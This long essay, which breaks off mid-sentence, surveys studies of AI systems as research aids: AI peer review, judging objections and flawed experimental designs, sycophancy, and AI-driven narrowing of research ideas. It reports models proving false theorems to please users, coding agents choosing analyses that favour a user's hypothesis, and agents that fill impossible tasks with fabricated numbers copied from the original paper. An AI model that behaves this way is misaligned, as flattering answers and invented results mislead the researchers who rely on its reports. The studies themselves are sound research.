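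Three groups have compared a single prompt with a system that reviews a paper in several steps. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from the AI conference AAAI. Their system examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance separately. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best results came from OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. Jayaram and colleagues tested Google's tool on real errors in proofs and equations from SPOT.

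| Source | Errors | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted | 42.9% | 63.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Planted in 24 papers | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 real, in 26 papers | 55.2% | 89.7% |

Google's tool has the highest score, but that score comes from the smallest test, where the tool found ten more errors than a single prompt did. Google was also testing its own product, and the model's training data may have included some of the retraction notices.

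None of these three tests reports precision, the share of objections that are correct. A system that objected to every sentence would find every error. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 makes about 19 comments per paper. Precision is hard to measure on real papers because an unexpected objection may be correct. Son and colleagues warn that the papers in their test may contain unrecorded errors.

Recall also depends on the kind of error. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 85.2% of planted experimental errors, such as misinterpreted results, but only 47.3% of small changes to equations. Biswas and colleagues' system did worst on errors about a paper's significance. The step devoted to significance found 53.3% of those errors, but the final review mentioned only 44.8% of them, so the system dropped some criticisms while compiling its report.

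The best evidence on precision comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
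| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but more of their correct points mattered. The comparison isn't quite even, because each AI could make at most five criticisms. Kim and colleagues think this limit holds the AI to a stricter standard, but it also excludes the minor points that lower a human reviewer's average.

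Many complaints about the AI reviewers were that they misunderstood the norms of a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis, although the experiment's collaboration normally keeps that material internal. In other cases, a model claimed that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias, although the paper devoted seven lines and an equation to the correction. But the models also read the submitted code, which one expert admitted he rarely does because it takes too long.

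Authors seem to tolerate a lot of wrong criticism. Google offered its tool to authors before the deadlines of two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning), and received 124 and 733 survey responses respectively. More than 90% at each conference called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. At ICML, 35.4% said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, and 31% ran new experiments because of it. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, far more than the number of survey responses, so the respondents may have been unusually satisfied.

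Opinions were more mixed at AAAI, where all 22,977 papers in full review received an AI review alongside the human ones. In a survey by Biswas and colleagues with 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

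Users of OpenAIReview's public website voted on only 2.5% of its comments, casting 407 votes in favour and 283 against. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort the disliked comments. It classed 38.5% as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial, but 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed. Votes therefore measure what authors find useful, and authors may not welcome important objections.

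### Arguments

Questions in philosophy and conceptual alignment research usually have no answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ratings of objections instead of conclusions. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection to it misses the point. The dataset contains 951 objections to texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Experts rated each objection on criteria including its strength, its correctness and how central its target is to the text.

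One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated this objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and said it identified a well-known fallacy. The experts gave almost full marks to a different objection, that the second premise brings in the moral claim by declaring all her beliefs true.

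Opus 4 is an old model, and this was one of its largest errors. The example still shows why false alarms are harder to dismiss in conceptual work. A person can look up whether a paper corrects for a bias, but has to think through the argument about Aunt Dahlia to see that a plausible objection to it fails.

Models wrote 478 of the 951 objections, and these were disproportionately weak. That doesn't show how good a typical AI objection is, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately kept many that their best automatic judges disagreed about.

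According to Epoch AI, the dataset has since grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts and become a benchmark called LMCA. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. Anthropic describes a broader Conceptual Reasoning Index, whose materials include 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

LMCA tests whether a model recognises a good objection. No published test seems to check whether a model, given a draft of conceptual alignment research, comes up with the objection that should change the author's mind. Many respondents to the 2022 survey of alignment researchers wanted this kind of comment on their drafts. A test could perhaps use old forum posts whose authors withdrew a claim after a reader's objection, much as SPOT uses retracted papers.

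A model that can recognise weak objections is useful in itself, because it could remove them before anyone has to read them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning a model on the expert ratings. The model's ratings improved, mostly because it got better at spotting low-quality objections, many of them written by models.

### Experimental designs

Criticism is most useful before an experiment runs, when fixing a mistake means changing only a few lines. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of criticism in *Tampered ML*, with alignment research in mind. They took experimental designs from published machine-learning papers and had a model add one methodological flaw to a copy of each, typically changing 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the copies, the flaw changes a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which caused the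 result. Other flaws include a metric that doesn't match the claim and test data that leaks into the method.

The model under test sees both designs in each order and succeeds only if it picks the sounder one both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. But a researcher normally has one design and no corrected copy to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored designs one at a time, it gave the sound version the higher score in only 68.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

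These results may understate the models' ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models. They also estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers. In other respects, the test is easier than real research, where a proposal can have several interacting flaws.

Models often noticed the flaw and still chose the flawed design. When shown each pair in both orders, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it chose the flawed design when the two texts were swapped. In another case, a model acknowledged that a design leaked information but preferred it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed".

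A researcher should therefore give more weight to a model's specific objections than to its overall verdict. In the deception project, a model's critique might well include the objection that a vague seller would score as well as a truthful one, but place it seventh and label it minor. The researcher has to recognise that this objection could overturn the result.

### Getting more useful criticism

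Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better on 896 of the harder pairs of experimental designs when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one of the designs was flawed. Naming the type of flaw helped even more. A researcher doesn't know the type in advance, but she can ask separately about confounding, leaks, unfair baselines and mismatched metrics. Asking this way may also produce more false alarms. Every pair contained a flaw, so the results can't show how many flaws the models would invent in a sound design.

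Researchers often ask for the single strongest objection, which saves reading time but can lower recall. In a benchmark Kim and colleagues built from their ratings, GPT-5.4 matched 26.6% of the best human criticisms when allowed five criticisms per paper and 42.3% when allowed 15. Precision stayed around 95%, though a model did the judging. One objection may be enough for a rough draft, but a longer list makes more sense before an expensive training run.

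Objections are also easier to use when they come with evidence that can be checked. Kim and colleagues required the AI reviewers to support each criticism with quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources. The scientists found the evidence sufficient for 97.1% of GPT-5.2's correct and relevant criticisms. When the criticism is that something is missing, a record of what the model opened is more useful than quotations. The best evidence against a mathematical claim is a counterexample. In one of the SPOT papers, Google's tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem, whereas the single prompt had accepted the false claim.

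Prompts can be written to exclude some trivial objections. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) reproduces a prompt that bans suggestions to add more baselines, because they apply to any paper. Thakkar and colleagues used a second model at ICLR to delete superficial or nitpicking feedback before reviewers saw it.

There is less evidence for hiding the draft's author from the model. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each objection from their human raters to avoid bias, but none of these studies measured whether a model criticises better when it doesn't know who wrote the draft. Hiding the author takes almost no effort and may reduce excessive praise.

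Using several models together catches more errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. But the researcher then has to check the false alarms from all six, and agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI reviewers are more likely than humans to make the same points. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans.

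## Do AI assistants agree with researchers too readily?

A model that can find a flaw in a draft won't necessarily report it. It may praise the draft because the author sounds proud of it, or withdraw a correct objection when the author argues back. A sycophantic research assistant may also claim to prove a false statement because the user asserted it, or interpret noisy data the way the user hopes. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) separates agreement with false facts from agreement with faulty reasoning. In research, faulty reasoning is harder to catch than false facts because every number in the argument can be correct.

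### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues gave early evidence of this in 2023, finding that both human raters and reward models could favour persuasive but untruthful answers.

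*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested four families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The models were asked to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. In some prompts, the user also said they had already made the choice. Later training increased this remark's effect on agreement in all four families. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers raised the effect from 19 to 42 percentage points.

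The effect was already 19 points before preference training, so that training probably isn't the only cause. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest that a model may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or may favour text that fits what the user has said so far. No one has yet established a reliable way to fix this in training. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) write in *FIGS* that even carefully filtered training data can produce a sycophantic model.

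### How much praise is worth

Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas is good, and her assistant praises 95% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an idea is good once the assistant has praised it is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.19}{0.83} \approx 0.23$$

Praise should therefore hardly change her mind. But if she thinks the assistant praises only 20% of bad ideas, the 0.8 × 0.8 in the formula becomes 0.2 × 0.8, and she will believe a praised idea has a 54% chance of being good.

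Asking again makes the mistake worse. If she gets praise three times and treats the answers as independent, she will be 96% confident that the idea is good. With the true rates, she should be about 30% confident, and less if the three answers tend to repeat each other. A lack of praise from this assistant is more informative, because it lowers the chance that the idea is good from 20% to about 6%.

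The 80% is only an illustration, but there is evidence that models rate research ideas too uniformly. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had three AI systems rate hypotheses that working scientists had also rated. The systems' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35. Encouraging the systems to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. The systems weren't talking to the person who proposed the idea, so a favourable rating can be nearly worthless even when the system has no one to flatter.

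The example also requires the researcher to misjudge her assistant, and people do seem to misjudge sycophantic models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models they tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility. Their 2025 preprint reports that people in a live conversation with such a model became surer that they were right, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If raters also prefer sycophantic models, training on their approval will reinforce sycophancy.

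### Examples that fit the hypothesis

An assistant can mislead a researcher without praising her or telling her anything false. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who has seen some data $d_0$, forms a hypothesis $h^*$ and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and return new data from the real process, so the user would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic one returns data $d_1$ that would be typical if $h^*$ were true. If the user takes $d_1$ for independent evidence, the average belief in any hypothesis $h$ afterwards is

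$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ equals the denominator, so the two cancel and the average belief doesn't change. Each individual still becomes more confident. Suppose the first data give a true explanation a 30% probability and a false one 70%, and 100 researchers pick their hypotheses in those proportions. After many conversations, about 30 will be nearly certain of the true explanation and 70 nearly certain of the false one. Their only mistake is assuming that the examples were a fair sample.

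Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

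| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another version, instructed to make participants feel intelligent, did no worse than the default, with 11.8% of participants finding the rule. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they lost confidence in their wrong guesses.

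More people dropped out of the random version before giving a final confidence rating, though not nearly enough to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. A bigger limitation is that this was a five-minute number game for members of the public, who couldn't propose their own sequences, whereas a researcher can run her own tests.

The result still suggests an easy precaution. If the researcher in the deception project tells her assistant that the trained seller has become truthful and asks it for some typical transcripts, it may pick truthful ones. She can avoid this by having a program draw transcripts at random.

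### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics offers a clearer test because the user's claim can be definitely false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used a model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false statements. For example, a problem about finding all functions that satisfy an equation became one about proving that a nonzero solution exists, when none does. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the statements, leaving 504.

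GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. A smaller model judged each answer by majority vote over three runs, and its verdicts matched human labels in 95% of a sample of 250.

Some of these failures may reflect a lack of mathematical ability rather than sycophancy. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, but only 21.5% when it could. The 21.5% is better evidence of sycophancy because in those cases the model had shown it could do the relevant mathematics. Petrov and colleagues also made the false theorem appear to be the model's own idea. This raised the failure rate by as much as 15.6 percentage points, so deference to the user can't be the only cause.

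The models in this test are now old, and the problems are well below research level. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder successor, BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove false statements made by altering claims from the abstracts of recent papers. A false statement about an idealised agent could be more dangerous than a false competition problem, because a researcher may have no official solution to compare with the proof. A Lean proof would help if the formal statement accurately expresses the original one.

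### Hopeful readings of data

Researchers can find the results they hope for even without AI. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a study in which researchers for and against immigration tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Agents make it easier to reach a hoped-for result because they can try many analyses quickly.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested what happens when a user asks an agent to choose the defensible analysis whose result is closest to a favoured hypothesis. Claude Code didn't usually relax its stated standards, but 12 of its 20 plans left out any standard for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, compared with 9 of 20 under ordinary instructions. At least 10 of those 12 ended in support for the hypothesis, compared with 2 of the 9. Codex, OpenAI's agent, never loosened its significance threshold to 10% in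 20 runs.

That instruction is blunter than anything most researchers would write, and obeying it isn't quite the same as flattery. It also shows why it's worth checking whether a plan has a criterion for failure, since without one both the agent and the researcher can call almost any result a success.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that a similar push towards confirmation made agents fabricate results. Some tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's from 90% to 60%. The agents filled the gaps with numbers from the original paper. The same pressure made Codex persist through errors on other tasks and cut its execution failures from 17.8% to 0.5%, so a user might well think the pressure had improved the agent.

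AI agents do not predictably refuse to manipulate an analysis. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. The wording of a request is part of the reason. One user of the assistant in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* asked whether there were valid reasons to justify removing a particular date, which sounds like a question about method but assumes that the removal can be justified.

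### Current models in longer conversations

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in conversations with simulated users who repeat requests, mention personal experience or argue back. One of these users is anxious about a performance review and wants to justify manipulating the data from a product experiment. The model replies five times in each conversation and fails if any reply is sycophantic.

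Failure rates across 390 scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure was giving up a supported position under pressure alone, which happened in 33% of conversations on average. These rates probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed in an additional run. Failures were least common in science and technology.

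About 94% of the failures came after the first of five replies. An even spread would already put 80% there, so the figure is weaker evidence for an effect of long conversations than it seems.

Parikh's results also suggest that newer models may have learned to resist only certain phrasings. He tested 106 models on choices with no right answer. Many recent models agree less when the user adds "right?" to a suggestion than when the user asks a neutral question. But when the user says "I've settled on Luna" and then asks whether it is the better name, agreement rises by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had already settled on an answer. An assistant that resists a researcher's leading questions may therefore still agree more readily when she states her view.

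### Supposed breakthroughs

The known case closest to alignment research comes from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss much of that research. A 2025 post, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, addresses the growing number of people who believe they have made an important discovery with a chatbot's help. It warns that far more people have been fooled than have made a real breakthrough, though this is the author's judgment, not a count. The post is a companion to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, which is for people whose chatbot has chosen a name for itself or expressed gratitude for its new identity.

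The breakthrough post recommends that readers check their idea even if they feel confident. One step is to show it to a leading model they haven't discussed it with. That model has no record of the earlier enthusiasm, though it could share the first model's blind spots.

One commenter on the post set a higher standard, saying that someone proposing an idea should know the state of the art well enough to find and understand the important papers, and should do the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The commenter wrote that most supposed breakthroughs are guesses with no numbers attached. Another reader suggested asking a model which field considers the problem worth solving and who its experts are, then using a separate query to ask what each expert would say. Having a model imitate experts is an easy way to collect objections, but its approval isn't independent.

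Such advice can fail. One reader, who had been developing a theory in the style of early cybernetics, half-convinced himself that the warning didn't apply because the AI had only helped to organise his reasoning. He kept working and contacted experts, who didn't reply. A professional could make the same excuse, since organising reasoning is a normal use of an assistant.

Another commenter agreed that the typical claimed breakthrough isn't real, but said real ones can't be ruled out in advance, because judges in blind tests have rated models' ideas as highly as people's or higher. Those ratings are a reason to test an idea, but they don't make a chatbot's enthusiasm for it better evidence that it's right.

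### Researchers and remedies

No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions professional researchers make with a sycophantic assistant and with a neutral one. The closest is a study by Bao and colleagues, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. The scientists considered ideas that resembled their own less novel but more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt them. This suggests that researchers will be receptive to an assistant that repeats their views. But the scientists may have had good reasons to think their own line of work was right, and the sample covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, with no machine-learning researchers.

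The evidence on remedies comes from tests of models, so it shows what changes their answers but not whether researchers make better decisions. The simplest remedy is to leave out one's own opinion. In Parikh's test, stating a preference raised agreement in 105 of 106 models. But no wording is perfectly neutral. The average rate of agreement with a neutral question varied from 31% to 71% depending on how he phrased it. A better check, based on his design, is to ask about each option in a separate conversation. If one answer is that metric A is better than metric B and the other is that B is better than A, neither is useful.

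Telling a model to put accuracy first helps a lot. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, such a prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%, although Kimi K3 still failed 22.3% of the time. The models also became colder towards users who had shared a worry, which most researchers would accept. All of them still updated when the user supplied good evidence.

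Asking DeepSeek-V3.1 to check a theorem before proving it reduced its failure rate on false theorems by 34.1 percentage points. Much of the gain came from answers that corrected the theorem without saying so and proved the corrected version, so a researcher would still have to compare the theorem proved with the one she asked about. Having a model pick the best of four of its own answers helped less, because it often picked a sycophantic answer over an honest one.

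Starting a new session is a sensible precaution, but neither Parikh nor Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether moving a disputed question to one improves the answer. A new session removes the accumulated pressure only if the researcher doesn't open with her conclusion.

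## Do researchers who brainstorm with the same models reach the same ideas?

Two researchers who each ask a model for project ideas in a new session may well get the same suggestions. Companies train their models on much the same text and then tune them towards answers that most raters like, which tend to be typical. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) adds that mainstream, English-language academic work dominates the training data, so agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. Every session with a model also draws on the same knowledge, while different people know different things. Ideas from separate sessions therefore tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

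A model can improve every researcher's list of ideas while leaving the group with fewer ideas overall. Suppose ten researchers each have three ideas and none of them overlap, so the group has 30. Each researcher asks the same model for help and replaces her two weakest ideas with its two best suggestions. If the model suggests the same two to everyone, every list is better, but the group now has only 12 ideas.

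AI can also reduce the variety of one researcher's ideas. If she asks for twenty suggestions, she may get only four distinct ideas, reworded, but she can notice that by reading the list. Overlap across a field is harder to notice because researchers often keep early ideas to themselves, as the MATS fellow discovered.

Each researcher can consider a narrower range of ideas without the field as a whole narrowing. An assistant that repeats each researcher's own views back to them would keep researchers different from one another. The preference for familiar ideas that Bao and colleagues found could have the same effect.

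### Better stories that were more alike

The best-known experiment on this question used fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned each person to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

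Access to one AI idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike, which Doshi and Hauser measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity to the other stories in the same group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. Writers with access to AI also produced stories about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, so they had partly anchored on its suggestions.

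Random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI ideas caused the stories to converge. But a researcher spends months on a project and hears from colleagues, so a bad or common starting idea has more chances to change.

### Repetition among research ideas

Research ideas from AI also look good individually but repeat each other. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 experts reviewed ideas on seven topics in language processing, including safety. They rated AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for ideas by 49 human experts, who said their ideas were typical of their past work, not their best. To get the AI ideas, the researchers generated 4,000 short ones per topic, but removing near-duplicates left only 200.

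The figure of 200 may be too low. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Even if only 0.5% of pairs of distinct ideas scored that high, an idea compared with 200 earlier ones would have a 63% chance of matching at least one by accident ($1 - 0.995^{200}$). The model clearly repeated itself a lot, but the rate depends on the threshold.

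Researchers in practice don't all type the same prompt. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku short biographies and publication titles for 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. They got 22 distinct directions. Two pairs of researchers got overlapping ideas, all about uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. A little personal context therefore prevents most exact repetition, at least in a group spread over three areas. Alignment researchers who work on the same problem would have more similar profiles, so their ideas would probably overlap more.

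### Similarity between different models

Using different models helps less than it could because their answers are often similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was almost as high, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

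Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. When they looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than first appeared.

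Neither group has answers from people to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues started collecting some but suspected that language models had written most of them. A human baseline matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Still, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models used the river, which is a lot of agreement for a request with so many possible answers.

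The same problem appears with more practical tasks. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that specific briefs and keywords made individual solutions more novel, but that models from different companies still favoured similar, mostly digital solutions.

### The range of topics in published science

If AI suggestions are narrowing science, published papers might eventually show it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI. On a map of topics, samples of the AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of the other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Scientists had an incentive to keep using AI, since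 those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

The study is weak evidence about brainstorming with chatbots. Most of the AI in it was older machine learning, and the papers clustered where data were plentiful. Hao and colleagues identified AI use from titles and abstracts, so a biologist who got her idea from ChatGPT without mentioning it there would have counted as a non-user. They also left out computer science, where most alignment research would belong, and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the narrowing.

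A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), found little change in the variety of papers' vocabulary after ChatGPT arrived. It compared pairs of papers using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Variety stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, but this began years before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. Much of an apparent sharp narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 disappeared when the researchers removed 105 boilerplate phrases about matters such as licensing.

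Their measure could miss convergence within a small field. Two randomly chosen papers share so little vocabulary that they score close to the maximum difference, and a few hundred people moving to one topic would hardly change the average. Scientists may also not be getting many ideas from AI yet. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 80% relied on general-purpose chatbots but used them more for writing and coding than for generating hypotheses.

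AI might even widen the range of research by helping people enter unfamiliar areas. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. But the scientists whose papers showed the most AI writing were already exploring new fields more than others before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the cause.

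In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that authors who adopted language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited slightly newer work. They found no sign of a shift toward better-known papers, which one would expect if the models simply repeated the mainstream. Their data end in June 2024, before tools that search the literature at length became common. Reading more widely also doesn't guarantee varied research, because people can come to a new field from different starting points and still ask the same question.

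### What a young field could lose

Variety is especially valuable in alignment because researchers haven't agreed on a method, or even entirely on the problem. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers many distinct concepts. If everyone pursues the same approach and it rests on a mistake, they all fail. For example, if fifty researchers accepted a model's suggestion to measure deception by counting false statements, they would all miss a seller who misleads buyers without lying, however well they ran their experiments.

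A formula from statistics illustrates how much a field could lose. If $n$ researchers choose directions, and every pair of choices has the same correlation $r$, the effective number of independent directions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Statisticians use this to work out how many independent measurements would be as informative as $n$ correlated ones.

| Correlation $r$ | 50 researchers | 100 researchers |
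|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

This example is only illustrative, since nobody seems to have estimated $r$ for research choices, and the text similarities in the experiments can't be used in its place. The formula shows that adding people helps very little once their choices are correlated, because the effective number can't exceed $1/r$. More output per person doesn't help much either. If AI doubled the number of projects from 50 to 100 but raised $r$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the effective number would fall from 8.5 to 3.3. If each independent direction had a 10% chance of solving some problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall from about 59% to 29%.

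Some overlap is useful because it helps scientists replicate and extend results, as Hao and colleagues point out, and alignment could probably use more replication. But researchers who unknowingly accept the same suggestion haven't chosen to replicate an important result, and they may not even compare their findings.

No published study seems to have measured whether AI has narrowed alignment research, but there are anecdotes. One attendee at an AI safety grant-writing day reported that the lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and the planned brainstorming never happened. The attendee thought the ideas were years out of date and that other teams had already pursued them, but the proposal stayed close to the list and won funding. The organisers also turned away ideas from people in the room, so the narrow range of ideas wasn't due only to ChatGPT.

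Alignment researchers can also converge without AI. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers formed two largely separate communities. A researcher who doesn't ask a chatbot may get her ideas from the same forum, mentors and funders as everyone else. The useful comparison is therefore between AI suggestions and the sources she would otherwise have used, but nobody has made it.

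### Ways to keep ideas varied

The easiest precaution is for researchers to write down their own ideas before consulting a model. Doshi and Hauser found that writers anchored on AI ideas, which gives some indirect support for this, but they didn't test whether thinking first prevents anchoring. Writing ideas down first would also do little good if researchers then dropped them for the model's more polished ones. A group can reduce that risk by collecting everyone's ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

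Switching between models probably adds a little variety, but less than the number of models suggests. Changing the prompt can do more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts, including one that told the model to work out what most models would say and then say something else. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. If all researchers in a field used the same prompt, they might converge on the same unusual answers.

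Assigning different starting points deals with overlap across the field directly. Xu and colleagues generated several candidate directions for each of 95 AI researchers from a detailed profile. Their program then chose one direction per researcher, at each step taking the candidate with the highest value of

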